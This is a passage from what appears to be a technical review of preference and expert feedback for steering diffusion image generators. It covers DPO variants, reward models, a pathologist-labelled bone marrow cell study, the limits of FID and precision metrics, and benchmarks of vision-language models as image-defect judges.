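A training step takes one pair, adds noise to both images, runs both networks on each and computes this loss. At the start the networks are identical, so both values of d are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 2,000, one of the settings Wallace and colleagues used, and the error on the winner falls by 0.001 while the error on the loser rises by 0.001, the loss drops to 0.02.

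A rejected image therefore has its own effect on training, because the loss falls when the network gets worse at reconstructing it. Once the gap is wide, σ levels off, so reconstructing the rejected image even less accurately barely lowers the loss, whereas with a negative weight the loss would keep falling.

However, the loss depends only on the gap. If the error on the winner rises by 0.001 and the error on the loser rises by 0.003, the loss is again 0.02, although the network has become worse at both. DPO trains the network to favour preferred images over rejected ones, but doesn't guarantee that its error on the preferred ones will fall.

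Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL on 851,293 image pairs judged by users of a public web application, after dropping the roughly 12% of pairs that were ties. Five crowd workers then judged each comparison between the model's output before and after training, and the majority preferred the trained version for 70% of one set of prompts and 65% of another.

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a variant called D3PO, which applies the DPO loss to single denoising steps. Each step draws the next image from a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to compute. The rater sees only the two finished images, and D3PO assumes that every step leading to the preferred image was better than the corresponding step leading to the other. This turns one judgement into 20 training examples. The assumption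 must often be false, since two images may share a good layout and differ only in a late detail.

D3PO also collects new labels during training. To reduce deformed hands, Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 images for the prompt "1 hand" in each of five rounds, marked the deformed ones, and treated the rest as preferred. The share of normal hands rose. This is a rare case of people labelling implausibility rather than taste, although noticing deformities such as an extra finger requires no expertise.

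The same study offers some evidence on whether penalizing bad images matters. For each of 300 prompts, raters chose the generator, out of four, whose image best matched the text.

| Fine-tuning method | Share of raters' choices |
|---|---|
| D3PO | 55.7% |
| Reward-weighted likelihood | 18.7% |
| None | 14.7% |
| Ordinary training on preferred images only | 11.0% |

The two methods that cannot make rejected images less likely did little better than no fine-tuning, or slightly worse, which fits the argument from the loss functions. But D3PO used newly generated and labelled images in each of its ten rounds, with 4,000 pairs per round, and the fresh labels could explain part of its lead. The raters also judged only how well images matched the prompt, so the result may not hold for plausibility.

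### Censored sampling with a few minutes of labels

Yoon and colleagues tested how few labels guidance needs. They assumed a generator that already makes good images some of the time, and tried only to stop it from making a particular kind of bad image, a task they call censoring. They labelled images themselves, trained a small reward model on the labels and left the generator unchanged.

| Images | Unwanted feature | Unwanted examples used | Labelling time | Before | After |
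|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sevens | A stroke through the 7 | 10 | Under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Churches | Stock-photo watermark | 30 | About 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Tench, a fish | Human face | 30, over three rounds | At most 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Bedrooms | Visibly "broken" image | 100 | About 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
| People, from Stable Diffusion | Embedded text | 100 | At most 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

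Where most images were acceptable, unwanted examples were scarce. Yoon and colleagues trained five reward models on the same unwanted images, each with a different random sample of an equal number of accepted ones. They multiplied the five outputs together, so one low score is enough to make the result low. If all five models give an image 0.9, the product is 0.59, but if one gives 0.1 instead, it falls to 0.07. In the watermark task, 3.0% of images still had watermarks with one such model, 3.8% with one model trained on all the labels, and 1.4% with the five combined.

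Two additions to the sampler brought the final improvements. One adjusts the predicted clean image directly to raise its reward before each step. The other repeats each step several times, adding noise back in between. Together they cut the share of broken bedroom images from 4.6% to 1.4%, but they require more computation per image.

For the tench, where more than two-thirds of the images contained a face, the researchers used a single reward model and labelled in three rounds. They labelled ten images with faces and ten without, trained the model, then twice generated new images under its guidance, labelled ten more of each kind and retrained it. The share with faces fell to 17.8%, then 7.5%, then 2.2%, and the sampler additions brought it to 1.0%. When they instead labelled all 30 of each kind at the start, using images from the unguided generator, the share fell only to 6.8%. Labels on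 guided images are more useful because the faces that remain are in images the current reward model gets wrong. Oertell and colleagues retrain their classifier on guided images for the same reason.

Guidance also outperformed resampling on the tench images. With the first-round reward model, rejecting every image that scored below 0.5 threw away 72% of them, and 32% of those left still had faces. Guidance with the same model left 17.8% with faces. The comparison is not quite even, because Yoon and colleagues set the guidance strength to 5, well above the level that matches the reward model's own probabilities. For the bedrooms, rejecting images that scored below 0.8 left 2.3% broken, better than plain guidance but worse than guidance with both additions.

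The number of labels needed also depends on how rare the fault is, because someone has to find the unwanted examples first. The number of labels this takes is roughly the number of examples needed divided by the fault's frequency. At a rate of 11.9%, finding ten crossed sevens should take about 84 images, and Yoon and colleagues needed about 100. If one cell image in a thousand had some impossible feature, finding ten would take about 10,000 labels. Repeated rounds therefore need many more labels once a fault has become rare.

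The faults were also easy to see. Even in the hardest task, the written rules for a "broken" bedroom covered distorted beds, bent walls and unrecognisable objects, but accepted rooms that violated gravity or had impossible reflections. The reward model therefore learned to detect visible damage but was not trained to judge physical plausibility. Three of the five tasks also started from a network that already recognised everyday objects, which helps with bedrooms but may be less useful for images of chromatin. The researchers used thousands of further labels to count unwanted images, but checked variety only by looking at the output.

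### General-purpose preference models

A reward model that has to work for any prompt needs far more human judgements than one that detects a single fault. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained ImageReward, released in 2023, on 136,892 pairs of compared images. Over two months, annotators graded four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts on match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them. The paper calls these "expert comparisons", but this report counts the raters as annotators rather than experts because they came from a data-annotation company, which trained them with written instructions.

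Wu and colleagues built the Human Preference Score, or HPS, without hiring anyone. On a public chat server, users of Stable Diffusion typed a prompt, received up to four images and sent one back for refinement. The researchers extracted 25,205 of these choices and fine-tuned CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, to score the chosen image above the others. The resulting model predicted the user's choice 43.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people and 26.1% for random guessing. A user's choice depends heavily on personal taste, so more data from other people will never make it fully predictable.

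Later models use larger networks and newer images. HPSv3 (2025) replaced CLIP with a vision-language model and trained on images from both old and recent generators. *HPSv3++* (2026) added about 212,000 image pairs, which people labelled separately for match to the prompt and "aesthetic quality". Both images in a pair come from the same recent generator, so the comparison resembles the one the reward model makes during fine-tuning.

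The aesthetic label in this dataset covers anatomical plausibility and physical common sense together with composition, colour and texture. It doesn't record whether an image lost because of an impossible hand or an ugly background, so a reward model trained on it can learn the difference only from patterns across many pairs.

The project also discarded any human label that both a vision-language judge and the older HPSv3 disagreed with. This removed about 34% of the prompt-match labels and 29% of the aesthetic labels. Many of these were probably mistakes. But if an annotator spots a fault that both models miss, the rule discards that label too, and the new model doesn't learn to catch the fault.

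The largest documented collection belongs to Arena, a company whose website shows visitors images from two anonymous generators and asks which they prefer. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a Bradley–Terry model on more than five million of these votes. They saved versions of the model early in training, when it had seen fewer votes, and fine-tuned the same generator using each version as the reward. A vision-language model then judged the fine-tuned generators' images against the original generator's.

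| Preference pairs seen by the reward model | Win rate against the original generator |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

More votes helped, with diminishing returns. The first tenfold increase raised the win rate by 7 points, and the next 56-fold increase raised it by 3.5. These gains are uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run tested on 1,000 prompts, where chance could move the win rate by about 3 points. The fine-tuning also used automated checks of image content, which accounted for part of the gain. Human voters confirmed the overall improvement. The best version gained 69 points on Arena's rating scale, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct contests with the original.

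The number of labels needed depends mostly on how many different things the reward model has to judge. Ten examples were enough for one handwriting variant, while models of general preference were still improving at millions of votes. A generator of bone marrow cells should be much closer to the handwriting case because it draws a limited set of cell types, though its faults are harder to see.

### Human raters in laboratories' training

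In the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), an annotation team graded six images per prompt from 1 to 5. The laboratory dropped every image graded 3, paired the good images with the bad ones and applied DPO, mainly to reduce structural defects. Discarding the middle grades leaves less training data but avoids pairs whose labels would be close to random.

*Z-Image* uses human judgement differently depending on the type of fault. Misspelt text and wrong object counts are clear-cut errors, so vision-language models proposed the preference pairs for DPO and people only checked them. For realism, visual appeal and finer points of the prompt, a reward model trained on human ratings scored the images and supplied the reward for GRPO. According to the report, this is because collecting preference pairs on subjective qualities by hand is slow and takes extensive expert annotation.

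Xu, Gao and colleagues asked annotators to grade fidelity separately from quality, with fidelity covering structural correctness, physical consistency and visible artefacts. They trained another reward model on portraits to detect wrong finger counts and distorted faces. Eighty professional artists labelled more than 130,000 images for the same project, but the team used those labels to train the model that evaluated the finished generator, not to produce the reward used in training it.

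Commercial laboratories therefore include judgements of structural faults in the human feedback they use for training, in order to reduce those faults. Any careful adult can recognise faults of this kind. None of these reports describes raters with professional knowledge of a specialised subject.

### Direct feedback from doctors

Bui and colleagues put doctors in that role. Their system, PrefPaint, adds synthetic polyps to colonoscopy images to give developers of detection software more training data. The user marks an area, the generator fills it with a polyp, and a doctor clicks "like" or "dislike". D3PO then updates the generator directly from these labels. The team chose D3PO because a hospital is unlikely to have the computers or the data to train a separate reward model. PrefPaint runs on one consumer graphics card, and a round of fine-tuning takes up to 20 minutes.

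To evaluate it, 28 people graded images from PrefPaint and three other methods from 1 to 5. Three of them were doctors.

| Method | Doctors, flat polyps | Doctors, stalked polyps | Others, flat polyps | Others, stalked polyps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion Inpainting | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| DreamBooth fine-tuning | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 Inpainting | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
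| PrefPaint | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

The doctors graded every method more harshly than the other participants did, and they saw a larger gap between PrefPaint and the rest. With only three doctors, the exact size of that gap is unreliable, but it is wide enough to suggest a real improvement.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. Two of the alternatives were general-purpose generators with no additional training, and DreamBooth learns from example images without judgements. Bui and colleagues did not train a version on labels from people without medical training, or on scores from a classifier, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from the doctors' knowledge and how much from preference feedback in general. They also do not report how many labels the doctors gave.

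## What happened when expert feedback was compared directly with a classifier?

Unlike Bui and colleagues, Sun and colleagues compared expert feedback with an automated signal, using images of bone marrow cells. They fine-tuned one generator on a pathologist's judgements, steered another with a classifier, and concluded that the pathologist's feedback helped far more.

### The generator and the pathologist's labels

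The real images came from the archives of an academic medical centre, and haematopathologists had agreed on the type of every cell. The 16 types cover most of a standard bone marrow count, including the stages through which red blood cells and neutrophils mature. Even experienced haematologists find some of these types hard to tell apart. Sun and colleagues used 128 images of each type for training (2,048 in all) and another 32 for testing (512 in all). Each image was only 64 by 64 pixels.

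The team tried several generators before settling on a small diffusion model that takes a cell type as input. An adversarial network failed to train properly. A latent diffusion model, which works on compressed images, produced attractive cells, but most did not match the requested type. Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on the same data, produced cells in an artistic style, and an expert could not recognise them as real bone marrow.

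A pathologist then examined 3,936 images from this generator, between 213 and 256 of each cell type, and rejected any that failed one of the seven criteria. The team recorded only whether each image passed, because a full checklist for every image would have taken too long. The pathologist accepted 1,484 images, or 38%. The acceptance rate ranged from 14% for basophils to 55% for polychromatophilic erythrocytes, which are red blood cells close to maturity.

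### The reward model and the fine-tuning loss

The reward model uses a ResNeXt-50, a standard image-recognition network already trained to classify cell types, to turn each image into a list of numbers. A smaller network in the model then combines those numbers with the requested cell type to predict the pathologist's verdict.

Sun and colleagues also added the 2,048 real training images to the reward model's data. They paired each image with a cell type drawn at random from the 16 types, and marked it plausible if the type was correct and implausible if not. About 1,920 of the images were therefore marked implausible. This taught the model to reject realistic cells of the wrong type without taking more of the pathologist's time.

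The fine-tuning loss has two terms:

L = E_synthetic[ −r(x, c) · log p(x | c) ] + β_r · E_real[ −log p(x | c) ]

Here x is an image, c is its cell type, r is the predicted plausibility and β_r is a constant. The first term is reward-weighted likelihood on synthetic images, and the second is ordinary training on real images. The pseudocode that Sun and colleagues added to the conference version multiplies each synthetic image's reconstruction error by its reward and each real image's error by a constant.

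The weight in the loss is almost certainly the predicted plausibility, as written above, but the paper's notation is inconsistent. The paper defines a label of 1 as "implausible", trains the reward model to predict that label, and weights the loss by the prediction. Taken literally, this would reinforce the worst images. However, the appendix describes the model's output as a plausibility score, and the loss comes from *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023), where 1 means "good".

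Lee and colleagues included ordinary training data because a generator fine-tuned only on its own output can overfit to a narrow set of images. Later medical work also combines a reward with ordinary training. *Doctor Approved* (2025), a study of synthetic skin-disease images, uses a similar two-part loss, and *CRAFT* (2026) adds a reward from a vision-language model to ordinary training on real images. Including ordinary training data is sensible, but it complicates the comparison with the classifier.

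### How the generators scored

The team compared the steered generators with the original in three ways. They computed precision, recall and coverage. They asked an expert to judge 400 images from the original generator and 400 from the one fine-tuned on feedback, 25 of each cell type. For each generator, they also trained a new cell-type classifier on 2,048 of its synthetic images and tested it on the 512 real images held back at the start.

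The last test yields an F1 score, which for each cell type combines the share of cells assigned to that type that actually belong to it with the share of that type's cells that the classifier correctly identifies.

| Signal | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Judged plausible | F1 of a classifier trained on the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 21% | 60.3 |
| Cell-type classifier | 74.8 | 43.9 | 61.3 | Not rated | 63.5 |
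| Pathologist's labels only | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not rated | 71.8 |
| Pathologist's labels and relabelled real images | 81.0 | 56.7 | 84.6 | 75% | 75.8 |
| (Real images) | – | – | – | – | 79.0 |

The full method outperformed the other generators on every measure. Real training images gave an F1 score 18.7 points higher than the original generator's. Steering with the classifier closed 17% of that gap, the pathologist's labels alone closed 61%, and the full method 83%.

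The paper also lists accuracies between 95% and 97% for these classifiers, but these figures greatly overstate how often the classifiers identify the right cell type. Each image counts as 16 yes-or-no decisions, one for each cell type, and misclassifying a cell makes only two of them wrong. The listed accuracies imply that the five classifiers in the table labelled 314, 331, 365, 387 and 405 of the 512 test images correctly.

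Steering with the classifier added 17 correct answers, or 3.3 percentage points. If the two results are treated as independent, those counts give a rough 95% interval from about 3 points worse to 9 points better. The pathologist's labels alone added another 34 correct answers, or 6.6 points, with an interval from about 1 to 12. The true intervals are probably narrower, because every classifier was tested on the same images. But the paper gives only one result for each method and doesn't measure how much repeat runs would vary. Its appendix reports an F1 score of 56.8 for what seems to be the same original generator that scores 60.3 in the main results. That difference is larger than the gain from the classifier, so the study doesn't establish that steering with the classifier improved results on this test.

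### Why recall fell while coverage rose

Steering with the classifier lowered recall from 52.0 to 43.9 but raised coverage from 57.0 to 61.3, although both are meant to measure variety. The generator may well have lost some variety, since Dhariwal and Nichol also saw recall fall under strong guidance. Steering may also have removed unrealistic outlier images, which inflate recall, and that would lower recall even if the generator still reproduced as many kinds of real cell.

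The pathologist's feedback raised all three measures, and Sun and colleagues highlight the gain in variety because nobody had asked the pathologist to judge it. Extra training on real images could account for some of this gain. They say they used held-out images for all their performance measures. However, all six recall and coverage figures match whole numbers out of 2,048, the size of the training set, and four of them match no whole number out of 512. This suggests that the team measured how well each generator reproduced its training images. If so, the generator with expert feedback had an advantage, because its fine-tuning included further training on those images.

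These measures also depend on the network that extracts the image features. Naeem and colleagues found that networks trained on everyday photographs can behave unexpectedly on very different images, and images of stained cells are very different from everyday photographs.

### The expert never rated the classifier's images

The study's most striking result, a rise in plausibility from 21% to 75%, compares expert feedback with no feedback. No expert judged images from the generator steered by the classifier, so their plausibility is unknown. The two signals can be compared only on the automated measures and the F1 scores.

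The F1 test measures how useful the images are for training a network to tell cell types apart. Images of the wrong type clearly harm that training, but an impossible feature that appears equally often in all 16 types may have little effect because it doesn't make the types easier or harder to distinguish. A generator could therefore score well while making many impossible cells.

### How the classifier steered the generator

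Sun and colleagues write that they included the gradient of the classifier's log-likelihood in the "training objective", and cite Dhariwal and Nichol for the method. But that method changes the sampler without updating the generator's weights.

The team may have used ordinary classifier guidance and described it loosely. If so, the two generators differ in mechanism as well as in the source of feedback, since only the pathologist's feedback changed any weights. Or the team may have fine-tuned the generator with the classifier's log-probability as an extra term in the loss. That would make the mechanisms more similar, but it is not the method they cite.

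The paper refers readers to the supplementary material for details, but the preprint's appendix has none. The conference version's appendix gives pseudocode for training the reward model, training the original generator, fine-tuning on the pathologist's feedback and adding new cell types, but not for the classifier's method.

The paper also omits the guidance scale and doesn't show whether the team tried more than one. The scale can decide the result, as it did in Dhariwal and Nichol's ImageNet tests, and a badly chosen one could make a useful classifier look nearly worthless.

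### New information for one generator only

The classifier learned to recognise cell types from labelled real cells, and the generator had already trained on images with the same kind of label, so the classifier's feedback could emphasise what those labels contain but add little new information. The pathologist supplied 3,936 new judgements of images this generator had made, which recorded where it went wrong. The expert feedback therefore contained much more new information than the classifier's, so the study compares different amounts of information as well as an expert with a machine.

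The full method also received much of the classifier's information. Pairing a real image with a random cell type and marking the pair right or wrong gives the reward model the same information that a cell-type label gives a classifier. The full method's F1 score of 75.8 therefore reflects both the pathologist's labels and the class labels. The version without relabelled images scored 71.8, which is a cleaner comparison with the classifier's 63.5 and reduces the advantage from 12.3 points to 8.3.

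Even that comparison is partly confounded. The reward model's image features came from a network trained to classify cells, so some class information was present anyway. For this version, the paper mentions removing the relabelled images only from the reward model's data, so its fine-tuning presumably still included real images. The paper reports no generator that received the same extra training on real images without the pathologist's labels.

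The pathologist also judged whether each image suited its requested cell type, so some rejections may have been for faults that a good classifier could catch. The paper's examples include a neutrophil whose nucleus should have been band-shaped or multilobed, and a red blood cell that was not red enough. Both faults involve features that help distinguish cell types. The team recorded only a yes or no for each image, so we can't tell how many of the 2,452 rejections were of this kind.

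### From 38% plausible to 21%

The pathologist accepted 38% of the original generator's images during labelling. In the later evaluation, an expert accepted only 21% of images that, according to the paper, came from the same generator.

| Cell type | Labelling round | Evaluation, original generator | Evaluation, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mast cell | 34% | 40% | 92% |
| Basophil | 14% | 16% | 100% |
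| Immature eosinophil | 23% | 12% | 80% |
| Mature eosinophil | 24% | 24% | 52% |
| Pronormoblast | 38% | 44% | 96% |
| Basophilic normoblast | 19% | 28% | 64% |
| Polychromatophilic normoblast | 50% | 24% | 68% |
| Orthochromic normoblast | 46% | 20% | 84% |
| Polychromatophilic erythrocyte | 55% | 20% | 76% |
| Mature erythrocyte | 47% | 20% | 96% |
| Myeloid blast | 54% | 20% | 84% |
| Promyelocyte | 42% | 20% | 64% |
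| Myelocyte | 51% | 8% | 56% |
| Metamyelocyte | 34% | 20% | 84% |
| Mature neutrophil | 31% | 8% | 68% |
| Monocyte | 32% | 12% | 40% |
| All images | 38% | 21% | 75% |

Chance cannot explain the drop. At the labelling round's rates, about 149 of the 400 evaluation images should have passed, give or take 20, but only 84 did. The mix of cell types doesn't explain it either, because weighting every type equally in the labelling round still gives a pass rate of 37%. Pass rates for five types stayed level or rose slightly, while the rate for myelocytes fell from 51% to 8%.

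The standard for judging images may have changed between rounds. The paper mentions "an expert pathologist" in one place and "an expert hematopathologist" in another, and doesn't make clear whether the same person did both rounds. A second person could have been stricter. If it was the same person, they could have become stricter after seeing thousands of these images, or they could have missed faults while working through 3,936 of them and looked more carefully at a smaller set.

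The way the images were presented may also have affected the expert's judgments. If the expert saw the original images alongside the improved ones, the originals could have looked worse by comparison. An expert who knew which images came from the fine-tuned generator might have expected them to be better. The paper doesn't report whether the team mixed the two sets or concealed where each image came from.

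Alternatively, the images themselves may have differed. A diffusion model's output depends on which saved version of the weights is used, the number of denoising steps and the sampling settings, and a change in any of these between the two rounds could have lowered the quality. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The size of the improvement depends on which explanation is right. If the expert applied one strict standard to both sets in the evaluation, or if the second batch of original images really was worse, the rise from 21% to 75% fairly measures the difference between those two sets. If contrast or expectation lowered the ratings of the original images, 38% may be the better starting point, which would reduce the gain from 54 percentage points to 37 overall and from 48 to 5 for myelocytes.

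### Fewer labels and new cell types

To find out how many labels the method needs, Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 10%, 50% and 100% of the pathologist's verdicts, fine-tuned a generator with each, and repeated the F1 test. The scores, which they chart without giving the values, rose with the number of labels. Even 10% of the labels, about 394 images or roughly 25 per cell type, produced an effect they call significant. Yoon and colleagues needed fewer for each of their visible faults, but this reward model has to cover 16 cell types and much subtler defects.

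The pathologist also helped the team add categories that were missing from the original labels. The dataset had grouped band neutrophils and segmented neutrophils, whose nuclei have several lobes, into a single class of mature neutrophils. Doctors often need to tell the two apart, because a high share of band cells can indicate an acute infection. The pathologist labelled examples of each subtype, and the team trained a small classifier on those labels. The fine-tuning loss combined the classifier's output with the plausibility reward. After fine-tuning, the generator could produce either subtype on request.

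A classification test of the new subtypes gave an accuracy of 71.9%, a precision of 68.0% and a recall of 82.8%. Those figures fit a test on 64 cells of each subtype, with 53 correct answers for one and 39 for the other. Guessing would get about 32 of each right, so the generator had learned only part of the distinction. It could not have learned this from a classifier trained on the original labels, because those labels did not separate the two subtypes. Once the pathologist had separated them, an ordinary classifier was enough for the generator to learn the distinction to this extent.

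### What survives the objections

The full method very probably made the images more plausible. The expert accepted 84 of 400 images before fine-tuning and 301 of 400 after, and the rate rose for all 16 cell types. Even from a baseline of 38%, the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. It is less certain how much of it came from the pathologist's labels, because the generator also had more training on real images. The best evidence that the labels mattered is the experiment with fewer labels, in which F1 scores improved as the number of labels increased. Extra training on real images would not produce that pattern if the amount of training stayed the same.

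The pathologist's labels also keep their advantage over the classifier, for these implementations and this test. The F1 test measures how well cell types can be told apart, which is the only thing the classifier was trained to do, so if anything it should have favoured the classifier. Even without any relabelled images, the pathologist's labels scored 8.3 points higher. But a poorly tuned guidance scale could account for an unknown part of that lead.

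The paper's broader claim, that human feedback adds something automated feedback cannot, goes beyond what this experiment tested. The only automated signal was a classifier that repeated what the generator had already been taught. The experiment did not include labels from people without medical training or software that checked the images against the seven criteria. The results therefore don't show whether the missing information had to come from an expert or could have come from any reasonably accurate judge of the generator's own mistakes.

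## What can automated signals detect about implausible images, and what do they miss?

The cell-type classifier in Sun and colleagues' study can detect a cell of the wrong type but hardly responds to faults in features that all types share. Other automated signals use different information, such as statistics of whole image sets, distances to real images, world knowledge encoded in a general model, or the generator's behaviour during sampling.

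### Telling real images from generated ones

A classifier trained to separate real images from generated ones could in principle learn to detect faults that occur in every class, because real images don't have them. But it can also succeed by detecting traces of the generator unrelated to plausibility, such as a faint regular texture.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, tested whether detectors of generated images rely on the faults people can see. Twelve annotators outlined the visible faults in about 3,000 images from 13 generators and sorted the faults into seven categories. Seven existing detectors were not consistently better at recognising generated images with visible faults than those without any. The team also estimated which pixels had influenced each classification. Those pixels overlapped little with the outlined faults, and the shared area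 was at most 9% of the two areas combined. A network trained on images from the paper's benchmark reached 89% accuracy with about the same overlap.

A classifier can therefore detect generated images accurately but still measure plausibility poorly. If it were used as a reward, the generator might learn to avoid the traces the classifier detects without correcting what makes the images implausible.

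### FID and its proposed replacements

FID gives one number for a whole set of images, so it cannot pick out a faulty image, and a rare fault barely changes it. Suppose one feature follows a standard normal distribution in real images, and a fault raises its average by 1. If every generated image has the fault, the feature adds 1 to FID. If 5% of them have it, the feature adds only about 0.003, because the mean shifts by 0.05 and FID squares that shift.

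FID can be zero even when many generated images share a fault, because it compares only the means and covariances of image features. Suppose real cells come in two equally common shapes, which a feature records as −1 and +1, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. A generator whose feature values follow a standard normal distribution has the same mean and variance, but 38% of its cells fall between −0.5 and +0.5, where there are no real cells.

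*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) shows with an extreme example that a good FID doesn't guarantee realistic images. Starting from noise, Chen adjusted 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, which is better than the 58.6 of 512 real photographs. No ordinary generator would do this by accident, and 512 images are far too few for a reliable FID.

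Ordinary generators now also score better than real photographs on FID, where lower is better. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, compared 50,000 real validation photographs with the ImageNet training set and got an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators score below that, and the team's own reached 0.72. But in the team's preference study, people preferred the real photographs to the images from every generator tested.

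Yang, Geng and colleagues also fine-tuned a generator to reduce the Fréchet distance directly, using features from different networks. Training with Inception features lowered FID from 3.31 to 0.81. Training with features from SigLIP2, a newer network trained on images and text, raised FID to 7.71, although the example images show better object structure. The team then measured the distance with CLIP, which was not used in this training, and divided it by the distance for real photographs. That ratio fell from 23.3 to 10.8 after training with SigLIP2, but only to 21.1 after training with Inception. This check isn't fully independent, because CLIP and SigLIP2 were trained on similar data, but FID clearly ranked these generators badly.

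*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) also describes cases in which stronger guidance or more sampling steps improve individual images while FID gets worse. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) finds that this is more likely when the real images are very varied, and that replacing Inception with a newer network doesn't remove the problem. FID also depends on technical details such as how software resizes and compresses the images. According to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026), degrading images further can improve their score.

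Researchers keep using FID because it is easy to compute, repeatable and often roughly right. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) still calls it a standard tool, and *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) notes that large human studies are often impractical.

Several replacements for FID address particular weaknesses. Yang, Geng and colleagues average the distance ratio over six networks. Real photographs score 1 on this measure and the team's best 256-pixel generator scores 1.89, a gap that FID no longer shows. Chen's ZID can detect a loss of variety because it compares how similar the generated images are to each other with how similar the real ones are. *MIND* (2026) compares more than means and covariances and needs fewer images. All three may rank generators better than FID, but they also compare sets of images, so a steering method can't use them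 to decide which image to reject.

### Precision and coverage

Precision classifies each image as inside or outside the region that real images occupy. This tests whether an image is typical more than whether it is possible. In Yang, Geng and colleagues' comparison, real validation photographs had a precision of 0.75, so a quarter of them fell outside the region. Every generator scored higher, between 0.76 and 0.82, probably because generators tend to produce typical images, while real photographs include unusual ones.

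An impossible image can also fall inside the region, because distances combine all features. Suppose a network describes each image with 2,048 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two real images averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of 128. A fault that moves one feature by 10 standard deviations would be obvious to anyone who looked at that feature alone, but it adds only about 100 to the squared distance, less than the ordinary variation between pairs of real images.

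In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) confirmed this weakness by testing 12 measures of realism and variety on artificial distributions with known differences. None of the 12, including precision and coverage, properly detected a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. Naeem and colleagues had already found that unusual real images also cause problems. Any impossible cell inside an outlier's very large sphere counts as realistic.

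The network may also fail to encode the defect. If two cells differ only in chromatin texture, and the network doesn't encode that texture, it maps both to the same point. This may be why the pathologist in Sun and colleagues' study rejected cells that scored well on standard measures of realism.

Coverage is more useful for finding missing variety. In one of Räisä and colleagues' tests, the real data had ten clusters and the synthetic data lost nine of them. Coverage passed whether the clusters vanished one at a time or all shrank together, while recall passed only when they vanished one at a time. But coverage, like the other five measures of variety, failed when a single broad cluster replaced two real ones. These tests use toy distributions, so they show that a measure can fail but not how often it fails on images.

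### Vision-language judges

A vision-language judge assesses an image without comparing it with a reference set. It can use what it learned in training about hands, shadows or spelling, and it can name the fault.

*SALART-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 such models do this, using 3,681 multiple-choice questions on 950 images. Half the images (475) contain one obvious defect, such as an extra finger or an elephant with two trunks. Most of these came from a search through about 13,000 pictures by recent generators, and the rest were made by regenerating a small part of a good picture until it went wrong. Another 356 images are real photographs of similar scenes, and the remaining 119 are the good originals of the regenerated pictures.

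For each defective image and each real photograph, the model had to indicate whether there was an obvious defect, name the affected part, choose the box around it and pick the correct description. It could answer "none of these" to the last three questions. The table shows some of the results. Its last column is calculated by applying each model's rates to the earlier example, in which 60 of every 100 generated images are plausible, and assuming that every flagged image is discarded.

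| Model | Defective images flagged | Real photographs passed | All four answers right on defective images | Share plausible after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% | 53.3% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% | 32.6% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.3% | 68.3% | 33.3% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% | 11.8% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 33.3% | 96.6% | 12.6% | 68% |
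| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% | 1.9% | 61% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.4% | 100% | 0.2% | 60% |

Most models either reported defects in clean photographs or missed real defects. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came closest to avoiding both errors, at least on the yes-or-no question. For filtering, a judge that wrongly flags too many images is more useful than one that flags none, because flagging none leaves the share of plausible images unchanged.

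That calculation assumes that a judge passes good generated images as often as real photographs, which is doubtful. On the 119 good generated pictures, where "none of these" was always the correct answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro never got all three follow-up questions right. Claude Opus 4.6 got them all right on 96% of real photographs but on fewer than 1% of these pictures. A filter built on either model could therefore throw away far more good images than the table suggests.

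A model may also correctly flag an image as defective but point to the wrong detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged nearly every defective image, but its part, box and description were all correct for only about half of them. Such errors matter less for discarding images than for repairing them or explaining to the generator's developers what went wrong.

Human raters got almost every answer right, but Zhang and colleagues kept only items on which three reviewers agreed, so their score shows that the questions were clear, not that people always notice defects. The subjects are also everyday ones. The team queried the commercial models in April 2026, and laboratories have released stronger ones since, so the figures are not an upper limit on what such models can do as judges.

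Xiao and colleagues had asked a similar question about five older models: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL3 8B, LLaVA-Next and DeepSeek-VL2-Small. They prompted each model to look for one category of fault at a time and draw boxes around any it found. Most scores were near or below those of random guessing. The main exception was malformed letters and symbols, where GPT-4o had an F1 score of 91.7, compared with 30.6 for guessing. A score below guessing mostly means that the model rarely reported any faults, since missed faults lower F1 sharply when faults are common.

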